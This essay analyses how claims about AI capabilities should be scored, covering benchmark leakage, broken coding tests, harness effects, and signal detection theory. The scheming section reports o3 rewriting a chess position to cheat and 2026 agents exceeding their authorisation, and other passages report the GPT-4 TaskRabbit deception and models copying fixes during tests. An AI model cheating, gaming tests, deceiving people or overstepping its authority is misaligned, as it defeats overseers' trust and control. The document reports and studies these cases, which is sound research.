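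Keeping a test private reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that models have trained on it. To test a company's model, Scale AI had to send the GSM1k problems to that company's servers. It assumed that companies don't train on such material, and held back a few problems in case they did. Outsiders also can't check a private test for errors, so Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. After that, a new model's high score might come from having trained on the problems, as with GSM8K.

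A test written after a model was trained would be safe from leaks without being kept secret. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The models did worse on the 2025 problems, although human contestants did better, which suggests that the models had seen the 2024 problems. This is only weak evidence, because problems that are easier for people can be harder for models.

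Because stated cutoff dates are unreliable, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only items written at least a few months after the cutoff or, for certainty, after the model's release. The stricter option rules out testing a model on the day it comes out, when most people want the score.

### Two coding tests that went bad

Leaks and faulty marking can be hard to separate, as two tests of programming skill show. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

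They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests called a function named get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In others, the tests checked for features the description left out.

By this count about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, and a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A forecaster who had bet that models would stall below 85% might have won because of faulty problems rather than anything the models lacked.

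The faulty problems helped to detect leaks, because a solver needs inside knowledge to pass them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. It may have learned this from public release notes, which programmers also read, rather than from the benchmark itself, but it still had information that the test was supposed to withhold.

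OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models over 15 turns of conversation to draw out details of the problems. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced some descriptions or repairs, in places word for word. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases. The results show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to any model's score, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

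OpenAI advised developers to use another test, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but had withdrawn the advice by July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public problems are broken. Investigators using AI agents counted 200 broken problems, and human engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of the problems cannot be solved as written.

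The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprising if nearly a third of the problems are broken. Part of the explanation is that some of the broken problems are too easy, because their tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. The other broken problems, about a quarter of the set, mostly reject good repairs or leave out requirements. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them, through lucky guesses, a good sense of how the project's programmers name things, or knowledge of the real repair.

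There is some evidence for the last of these. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the fixes from the projects' histories. This leak happens during the test, so checking the training data would not reveal it.

The audits show that nobody can tell from these two tests how much coding models improved. The models may still have improved, since scores on the sound problems may have risen too.

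### One model, one day, two scores

Leakage cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, for the same model on the same set of games, so the model's exposure to the games in training was the same in both runs, and it gained no capacity between them. The testers changed the harness, and the best runs with each harness also differed in reasoning effort. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

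OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official set-up. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the reasoning was kept and the old moves were summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to a set-up that kept the model from showing what it could do.

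The harness explains only part of the difference, though. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the same Standard harness, a gap of about 55 points. This is good evidence that models have improved at this kind of game.

Harnesses also make it harder to tell who passed. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This could mean that the model had the capacity all along and the first testers failed to bring it out, or that Nvidia's engineers supplied what the model lacked. The second reading is more plausible the more of the game-solving a harness does, and much less plausible if the harness merely stops deleting the model's notes. ARC Prize reports scores from both of its harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize thinks a future general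 AI should be able to manage with. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Scores can also change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. The post first gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations have a few points of noise. A scorer who uses a launch-day figure to settle a bet should at least save a copy of the page.

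### When the failure is the doubtful part

The best-known dispute about a failure followed *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted a test they could make harder in small steps without relying on published problems, so they used puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

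The models handled small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Their reasoning also became shorter near that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with a great deal of help from Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that most of the collapse came from the design of the experiment. His best point concerns a puzzle in which pairs of actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three places for the larger groups, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. The models scored zero on these impossible puzzles, and those results should not count.

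Lawsen is less convincing about the Tower of Hanoi. He estimates that a model needs about ten tokens per move, so the solution would take about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, which made sizes above 12 impossible within the limit. But most models collapsed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits this, having corrected an earlier version that put the limit at six or seven discs. He now says that the models chose to stop early, and he cites a replication in which one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

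Stopping early counts as a model's failure only if a better prompt would not have prevented it. If the model finishes the list when told firmly to continue, the testers had prompted it badly. If it goes wrong at move 300 however they ask, it lacks an ability, though perhaps only the ability to carry out a long, repetitive procedure reliably. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would produce 10,000 of them without a mistake only 37% of the time.

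Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy. He ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and of the four models he names, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues had tested. A bigger problem is that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could write that program from memory. The models may therefore have passed because of leakage, even if the earlier failure was due to poor elicitation. Asking for a program for a new puzzle, with rules that no textbook contains, would have avoided both problems.

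The original results therefore support a narrower claim than either title suggests, which is that the models of early 2025 could not write out long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi in this set-up. A later model that does so may be better at planning, or just more likely to write out all 511 moves.

### Can leakage excuse everything?

A sceptic can dismiss every pass by saying the test must have been in the training data, and no test result can refute this, particularly as companies rarely let outsiders look at the data. An enthusiast can likewise excuse every failure, because there is always another prompt or harness to try. Both explanations are sometimes correct, but anyone who offers one should say what else would be true if it were right.

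If leaked items explain a score, the score should fall on new items of the same difficulty. GPT-4o's score on school arithmetic fell by 0.2 points between GSM8K, the original test, and GSM1k, the new one. With this many problems, chance could plausibly have hidden a true fall of about two points, and GSM1k may be slightly easier, which might hide another point or two. Leakage could therefore account for perhaps four of GPT-4o's 93 points, so the other 89 need a different explanation. Yi-6B-Chat lost about a fifth of its score on the new items, which supports the view that leakage had inflated it.

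Testers can also remove a source of help and measure how far the score falls. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by the code editor company Cursor. Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, at its highest setting, came from looking up the actual fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

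Only 14 of the 87 points disappeared when the model could no longer look things up, although the 63% alone would suggest that about 55 were undeserved. The model could apparently pass about three-quarters of the problems behind those 55 points without looking anything up. But the 14 points reflect only copying during the test, and some of the remaining 73 may still come from repairs that the model saw in training.

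Even a rough limit on leakage changes the result of Bayes' rule. If checks lower the chance of a leak from 50% to 10% and everything else stays the same, a pass on the old test raises the probability that the model has the capacity from 40% to about 84%, rather than to 60%.

The model has probably learned this type of problem from older ones that resemble the new ones. That isn't leakage, just as pupils who practise on similar word problems haven't seen the exam in advance.

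## Does a claim about today's models cover their successors?

Even if a later model passes a test fairly, the result refutes an old claim only if the claim covered that model. People were already arguing about this over chess in the 1960s.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this absurd. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," he wrote, with only two years left before Simon's deadline.

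In 1967 Dreyfus himself lost a chess game to a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game, and he describes it with open pleasure in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). After the game, the SIGART newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. The word "still" is missing from the quotation as Papert reproduces it.

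Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and made no prediction. Papert asked whether it was a "mere" statement of fact. Dreyfus had also written that digital computers could not show intelligent behaviour. Papert asked whether, if a computer did so the next day, Dreyfus would say that his claim had been true when he wrote it.

Both men had a point, because the 1965 paper makes two kinds of claim. The sentence about amateur chess is about the programs of its day, so a program finished later cannot refute it. (It was disputable even then. Dreyfus himself quotes Simon's group as saying that a program of 1957 had played two "passable amateur games".)

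Dreyfus's other claim is much broader. He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and placed chess in one that digital computers could manage only to a small extent. Significant progress on that kind, he wrote, would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. He reasoned that a program choosing moves by rules of thumb needs a definition of, say, "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the move requires. Dreyfus argued that a computer must either cut the definition short and play crudely, or keep circling through it and never move.

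Dreyfus's thesis about chess covers every digital computer and has no date, so later programs count against it. IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion in 1997. Its definitions were probably crude by Dreyfus's standards, but it made up for them by examining enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus was right to mock Simon's forecast, which was thirty years out, but his own thesis was false.

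Dreyfus reported that one child had beaten one program, but later accounts turn this into a claim about computers in general. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. The blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, says he believed a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), his later book, *What Computers Can't Do*, is more careful. It says that no program could beat an amateur in 1965, and in it Dreyfus calls himself a rank amateur.

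### One sentence, two scores

In 1959 another philosopher, Michael Scriven, said that machines were "already capable of a good game" of chess. If we score his claim and Dreyfus's against today's machines, Scriven was right and Dreyfus was wrong. If we score each claim against the machines of the year it was written, Dreyfus does well and Scriven does badly.

Likewise, whenever machines gain a capacity, "machines cannot do this" becomes false and "machines can do this" becomes true. A scorer who ignores when claims were made therefore gives the inflationary reading more points every year, even if nobody makes a new claim.

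Scoring claims only against the models available at the time has the opposite fault. People mostly argue about tasks at the edge of what current systems can do, and there "they can't" is often correct. Someone who says it about every such task will have a good record with no idea which tasks models will manage next year.

Suppose that in 2021 two commentators argue about 20 tasks that no model can yet do. For each task, the sceptic says that models cannot do it and the enthusiast says that they can. By 2026 models can do 12 of the tasks.

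| Claim, made of 20 tasks in 2021 | Correct as of 2021 | Correct in 2026, dates ignored |
|---|---|---|
| "Models cannot do this" | 20 | 8 |
| "Models can do this" | 0 | 12 |

Neither column measures foresight, because neither the sceptic nor the enthusiast said in 2021 how many of the tasks they expected models to manage by 2026. If the sceptic had said 7 and the enthusiast 19, the sceptic would have been off by 5 and the enthusiast by 7, even though the undated score favours the enthusiast.

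The asymmetry holds only where a capacity grows from one model to the next. It disappears where the capacity stays the same and reverses where it shrinks, for instance because a developer has trained a new model to refuse something the old one did.

### Failures that outlive the model

Papert complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early work and wrote as if the child's victory in 1960 were the latest event in computer chess. Bowman found a similar habit among language researchers in 2021.

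Bowman's main example concerns SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could fool the best models of the day, but not people, by adding text to the passages. Researchers took the result seriously and kept citing it. A prize-winning paper of 2020 cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". By then developers had changed how they built such systems and had started pretraining them on large amounts of text. Bowman gives these scores, which measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones (100 is perfect).

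| Model | Year | Original test | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved on both altered sets, from 61 points to 31 and from 50 to 23. Anyone who quoted the 2017 figures in 2020 was describing much weaker systems. But XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first altered set than on the original test, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. A 2020 paper saying that the new models were still fairly easy to distract would have been right, and could have cited those models' own results.

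Bowman then looked for the same problem in research on pretrained models generally. He randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing the limitations or workings of such models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years in a similar check of another conference late that year.

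Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers often choose an older model to reproduce effects that others have found in it. Bowman thinks many of them could still have added a newer model with little effort, since several newer models worked almost exactly like BERT. The choice of model could change the results a lot. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a successor, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

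The lag is most misleading in literature reviews. A reviewer sets the successes of the best current systems beside the weaknesses of the best systems from a few years earlier, and unless someone points out that these are different models, the weaknesses seem to discredit the successes.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast systems improve. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can carry out on their own doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold during a two-year lag and 35-fold during a three-year lag. METR's figures from January 2026 suggest that the recent pace has been faster.

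Bowman's own paper partly has this problem. It appeared in conference proceedings in May 2022, but the newest model in its SQuAD table dates from 2019. Bowman says he knew of no later results on the altered questions.

### Tests built to be failed

Some test sets consist of questions that a particular model got wrong. The question writers can try each question on the model as they work, and they usually earn more for those it gets wrong. Such questions can expose weaknesses that an ordinary test misses, but the model's score on the finished set is close to zero by construction, however good the model is. Bowman points out that a careful human could also score 0% on a set built this way, because annotators often disagree about the right answer and the set could contain only questions where that person disagreed with the majority.

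Researchers nevertheless cited low scores on one of these sets as facts about language models. One paper used them to claim that the models ignore negation. That may have been true of some models, but low scores on questions chosen for their difficulty don't show it.

These sets can also make successors look better than they are. Suppose a model gets 5% of all questions of some kind wrong, and a test contains only those questions, so the model scores zero. A second model also gets 5% wrong, but its errors are independent of the first model's, so it scores 95% on the test. The scores would suggest a huge improvement, even though the two models are equally good. Real models that share a design and training data make many of the same mistakes, so the jump would usually be smaller. Still, some of the improvement on any set of this kind comes only from the models making different mistakes. The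 same applies to a critic's collection of prompts that the latest chatbot got wrong.

### Why do researchers understate?

Bowman presents most of this as an overreaction to hype. Readers of an early draft suggested more ordinary motives. A researcher with a new method to publish benefits from making existing systems look as bad as possible. Some papers cite Jia and Liang to introduce a problem that they then claim to reduce, which seems unlikely to dampen enthusiasm. Others seem to have copied an old description without checking whether it still held. Bowman agreed that his account of their motives was somewhat too charitable.

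An author's motive matters in scoring. Someone who writes that current models cannot handle distracting sentences, and then presents a model that can, is hardly defending a deflationary reading. The outdated claim about the old models should count as an error, but one made by someone promoting a new model. A scorer who attributes every such claim to the sceptics will blame them for mistakes made by people who were optimistic about their own inventions.

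### How far a claim reaches

The scope of a claim determines which later evidence can bear on it.

| What the claim covers | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| One system | GPT-2 thinks that people from Trenton speak Spanish | More tests of GPT-2 |
| A method | Chess programs that rely on rules of thumb cannot play well | Any program built that way |
| Scaling alone | Larger language models with the same training will go on making such mistakes | A larger model with the same training |
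| Every digital computer | Serious progress in chess needs a different kind of machine | Any digital computer |
| What is possible by definition | Training on text alone cannot lead to meaning | Arguments about the definition |

Claims about one system are the safest, though they can still be wrong. A better prompt, for example, may show that GPT-2 could do more than its testers thought. The claims in papers that examined only BERT were of this kind, and most were probably true. Problems arose when people cited these papers as evidence about language models in general.

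The last row comes from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained only to predict text has access only to the form of language and cannot learn meaning from it. Bowman accepts the argument for some definitions of meaning, including meaning as the relation between language and a reality outside it. A system trained only on language has no access to that relation.

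Bowman points out that, under this definition, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone, use it to interpret every sentence, and still involve no meaning. So the argument implies nothing about how well such a program would translate. It also doesn't cover systems that have learned from something besides text, such as pictures.

Many researchers cited Bender and Koller's argument as if it were an experimental finding. One paper credited them with showing that language models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the test data, which is a claim about behaviour. Another cited them as proving that meaning cannot be learned from form alone, then proposed a change to training as a remedy, although the changed model still learned only from form. If the proof holds, no such change can teach a model meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, so any improvement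 must be in something else.

A scorer should therefore leave the argument out of any tally of predictions, because a text-only model's translations, however good or bad, neither refute nor support it. The scorer can score the separate prediction that a text-only model will never translate well, but only for whoever made that prediction.

### Scaling alone

Papert wrote in 1968 that even if past failures showed that a task was beyond the computers researchers had used, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do it. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the puny ones of the first decade.

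In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus suggested that developers might already be getting diminishing returns from making neural networks bigger, and he wanted them to combine the networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Judged by its title alone, the essay was a bad forecast, since the models of 2026 can do a great deal that those of 2022 could not. Marcus says he was talking only about scaling, meaning more parameters, text and computing power with no change of method. The title doesn't include that limit, but his call for a hybrid makes little sense unless he expected AI to improve by other means.

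His critics can point to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had much the same design but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. In Scott Alexander's informal test, a later version of GPT-3 handled most of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. This is good evidence that most of those failures didn't call for a new kind of system. The test doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had probably given that version extra training in following instructions. It also covers only nine prompts and one increase in size, so it can't show that the next hundredfold increase would bring as much improvement.

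Since then the comparison has become harder. Developers have kept building large models, but they have also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They have also connected models to tools such as search engines and software that runs code. When a model of 2026 solves a problem that the models of 2022 could not, any of these changes may be the reason. Marcus has argued that models which write and run code are a version of the hybrid he wanted. A critic can answer that the core is still a neural network trained on text, and that a model may not need the tools it uses.

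Removing the additions one at a time could settle part of this. Suppose a 2022 model scored 20% on some test. A new model scores 90% with its tools and 75% without them, and the same network scored 50% before reinforcement learning. If that earlier network differed from the 2022 model only in size, scaling accounts for 30 points of the gain, reinforcement learning for 25 and tools for 15. The claim that scaling had stopped working would then be false, but the claim that scaling alone would not reach 80% would still hold, at least up to the size the developer chose. The split would depend on the order of removal, because reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use the tools. Outsiders can seldom run this test, since the developer keeps the intermediate versions private.

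Experiments also can't settle what an ambiguous claim meant. Developers now use large amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether someone who wrote "scaling" in 2022 would have counted that. Enthusiasts will want to call it scaling, and sceptics will want to call it a new method. If the meaning isn't clear from the original text, a scorer would do better to mark the claim as unclear than to choose a reading in order to reach a verdict.

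### Scheming in 2025 and afterwards

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues argue that the research available in 2025 was not rigorous enough to support strong conclusions, in either direction, about the models of the time. They state that they are not claiming scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

Researchers reported that two models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often cheated when they played a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, but R1 did so in 8%. The researchers had also counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly.

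The critics expected some readers to object that nobody really believes current models are scheming, and that the worry is about later ones. They replied that the scheming papers are written in the present tense, and that one of the main ones is called *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. So both sides made claims about the models of 2024 and 2025, and both may be tempted to remember them as claims about those models' successors.

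In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers) went beyond what anyone had authorised them to do. These incidents do not count against the main claim of *Lessons from a Chimp*, because that claim is about whether the evidence available in 2025 was good enough. They also do not vindicate the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, because what an agent did in 2026 cannot show that an earlier model was scheming in 2024.

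The incidents matter more to a reply that Summerfield and colleagues make near the end. They address the objection that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to, and answer that the risk is of a different order, because if models are fully compliant "you can tell them what to do". An agent that oversteps its limits does not make this answer false, since the answer is conditional on full compliance. But the answer gives no reassurance about such an agent, so it is not a general reassurance.

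Whether the agents were scheming is a separate question, because the definition requires covert and strategic pursuit of a misaligned goal. An agent that breaks into a system because this is the quickest way to finish its assigned task has exceeded its authority, but it may have hidden nothing and had no goal besides the one it was given. Investigators would need to establish what, if anything, the agent concealed, what its instructions were, and how many similar runs passed without trouble. They would need the number of similar runs because Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes applies to alarming incidents as much as to impressive feats.

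Summerfield and colleagues grant that their comparison with apes is imperfect, because the capabilities of AI models are growing fast and those of chimpanzees are not. They add that nobody knows whether the tendency to scheme will grow along with the ability. Since this is not a forecast, the behaviour of later models should not count for or against them.

### "I meant current systems"

People whose broad claims have failed often say they were only talking about the systems of the day, and sometimes that is true. The word "still" in Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess is good evidence that he meant only those systems. A named model or a table of results is also good evidence that a claim was limited in this way.

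When the wording is unclear, it helps to look at what the writer concluded from the claim. Dreyfus inferred from the poor play of chess programs in 1965 that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion". That inference extends well past 1965, so he couldn't defend it by saying that the programs had been bad at the time. Similarly, someone who wrote in 2021 that language models cannot write working software might have concluded that students need not worry about careers in programming. That conclusion follows only if the claim holds for as long as those careers last.

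Papert saw that Dreyfus's loss to Greenblatt's chess program would cause him trouble however he interpreted it. Dreyfus could say that the program was not a significant development, since it played only respectable tournament chess and had not won the championship. But then the researchers he called deluded might have been hoping for no more than ordinary human competence, and would have been right. Or he could admit that the program was significant and that he had been mistaken about chess. Then he would have to explain why anyone should trust the same kind of evidence that the boundary was near for translation or vision.

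Enthusiasts do something similar when they take credit for a claim that was false of its original subject but became true of a later one. In 1978 Francine Patterson, who had taught signs to a gorilla named Koko, announced that language was no longer "the exclusive domain of man". Summerfield and colleagues remark that she was ultimately right, except that the first non-human to master language was an AI system. They are joking, and Koko's signs gave Patterson no insight into chatbots.

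It is easy to confuse a claim about one AI model with a claim about its successor, because the two often have nearly the same name. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and had claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had to operate the website because the model could not browse. Later agents can browse, but if one of them hires and deceives somebody without help, the popular story that GPT-4 did so will be as misleading as before. Alexander's announcement in 2022 that he had won his bet was likewise premature, even though an image generator did pass in 2025.

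An early enthusiast can still deserve credit for foresight. Someone who said in 2019 that GPT-2 understood stories was probably wrong about GPT-2. If she also wrote that its successors would answer hard questions about whole novels within six years, she made a forecast that a scorer can check. Without that second claim, she made no forecast to credit, and neither did a sceptic who wrote only that GPT-2 did not understand stories.

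## How can a default be scored, as opposed to a single claim?

A scorer can mark an old claim true or false once she has worked out what it covered. She can't mark a default that way, because a default is a policy for unclear cases and can be judged only over many of them. A reader who follows a default can make two kinds of error. A false alarm credits a model with a capacity it lacks, and a miss denies a capacity it has. An inflationary default produces more false alarms, and a deflationary default produces more misses. Without better evidence, a reader can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so someone who denied every capacity would raise no false alarms but would miss every capacity that was there.

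### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, deals with this trade-off. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. She may miss few aircraft because she is good at telling aircraft from noise, or because she reports nearly every blip as an aircraft. The theory measures her skill separately from how readily she reports an aircraft.

Evidence for a capacity can be placed on a scale from feeble to overwhelming. A real capacity can produce weak evidence if a clumsy prompt hides it, and a model without the capacity can produce quite strong evidence if it has memorised the answers. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve in both cases, with equal widths but a higher centre for real capacities. The unclear cases fall where the curves overlap.

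Two numbers then describe a reader. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the reader tells real capacities from absent ones, and a d′ of 0 means she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the point above which she credits the capacity, measured from halfway between the peaks. A reader with a high *c* demands a lot of evidence.

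Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean, so that Φ(0) is 50%. Then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − *c*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − *c*)

The hit rate is the share of real capacities that the reader credits to the AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent capacities that she credits to it.

An interpretive default is roughly a choice of *c*, which sets how much evidence a reader demands before crediting a capacity. Two readers with a d′ of 1.5 are equally good at reading evidence, but they can differ in *c*. A deflationary reader who sets *c* at 0.75 credits 50% of real capacities and 6.7% of absent ones. An inflationary reader who sets it at −0.75 credits 93.3% of real capacities and 50% of absent ones.

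### The same readers at another base rate

Their records depend on the base rate, which is the share of claimed capacities that are present. This table shows how many cases out of 100 each reader would get right on average, with a neutral reader (*c* = 0) for comparison.

| Reader (d′ = 1.5) | 20 real capacities | 50 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary (*c* = 0.75) | 85 | 72 | 59 |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 77 | 77 | 77 |
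| Inflationary (*c* = −0.75) | 59 | 72 | 85 |

If 20 of the 100 capacities are real, the deflationary reader correctly credits 10 of them and denies about 75 of the 80 absent ones. The inflationary reader credits about 19 of the 20 but denies only 40 of the 80. If 80 are real, their total numbers of correct answers swap, although neither reader judges evidence any better or worse than before. So the better record may reflect only the base rate of real capacities.

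A plain count of correct answers can rank a poor judge above a good one. If 20 of 100 capacities are real, a sceptic with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.9 would get about 80 cases right, while an enthusiast with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of −0.75 would get about 67. Someone who denied all 100 without looking at the evidence would also get 80.

A scorer who knows which capacities were real can work backwards from a reader's hit and false-alarm rates to her d′ and *c*. Suppose a reader credited 14 of the 20 real capacities and 8 of the 80 absent ones, a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Writing z for the inverse of Φ, her d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.1), or about 1.8, and her *c* is −[z(0.7) + z(0.1)]/2, or about 0.4. She is therefore a better judge than either of the two readers above, and mildly deflationary. These estimates are rough, because two more hits would have raised her d′ to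 2.1 and two fewer would have lowered it to 1.5.

Better tests make the choice of default matter less. If a new method raised both readers' d′ from 1.5 to 4 and they kept their criteria, then with 20 real capacities the deflationary reader would get about 98 cases right and the inflationary reader about 91, and the gap would fall from 26 cases to about 6.

### What the errors cost

Counting correct answers treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If 20 of 100 capacities are real, the deflationary reader makes 10 misses and about 5 false alarms, while the inflationary reader makes about 1 miss and 40 false alarms. Switching from the deflationary to the inflationary default avoids 8.7 misses but adds 34.7 false alarms, so the inflationary default is better if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

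| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Deflationary total | Neutral total | Inflationary total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23 | 41 |
| 4 | 45 | 36 | 45 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 53 |

When a miss costs exactly four times as much, the two defaults tie and the neutral reader does better than both. In general, the cheapest criterion is

*c* = ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)] / d′

where *p* is the base rate, *F* the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and ln the natural logarithm. With a base rate of 20% and equal costs, the best *c* is about 0.92, so even the deflationary reader is slightly too generous. If a miss costs ten times as much, the best *c* is about −0.61.

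For a low-stakes capacity, such as writing a passable sonnet, neither error does much harm, so the base rate matters most. For a high-stakes capacity, it matters which error does more harm. If evaluators overlook a model's ability to break into computer systems, its developer may release it without safeguards, whereas a false alarm mostly leads to extra testing. An inflationary default can then do less harm than a deflationary one even though, in the example, 40 of the 59 capacities it credits are absent. But if a hospital wrongly credits a model with the ability to read X-rays, the error harms patients. So a sensible person might hold an inflationary default about hacking and a deflationary one about medicine, and a scorecard that mixed the two kinds of claim would hide that difference.

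People who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about how much evidence to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes an example from animal welfare. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed treating a whole order of animals as sentient, or able to feel, once researchers had found one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Michael Woodruff found this too lenient and wanted many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown found it too strict, because several weak signs may point the same way even when none is statistically significant.

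### Claims with probabilities

None of this gives anyone a reason to believe that a model has a capacity. We can take precautions against hacking by a model that we think probably cannot hack. This is a good reason to ask readers for probabilities. A reader can put the chance of a capacity at 15% without choosing a criterion, and the people who would be harmed by errors can choose their own. It is better to treat the capacity as present when its probability is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. That threshold is 20% if a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, and about 9% if it does ten times as much.

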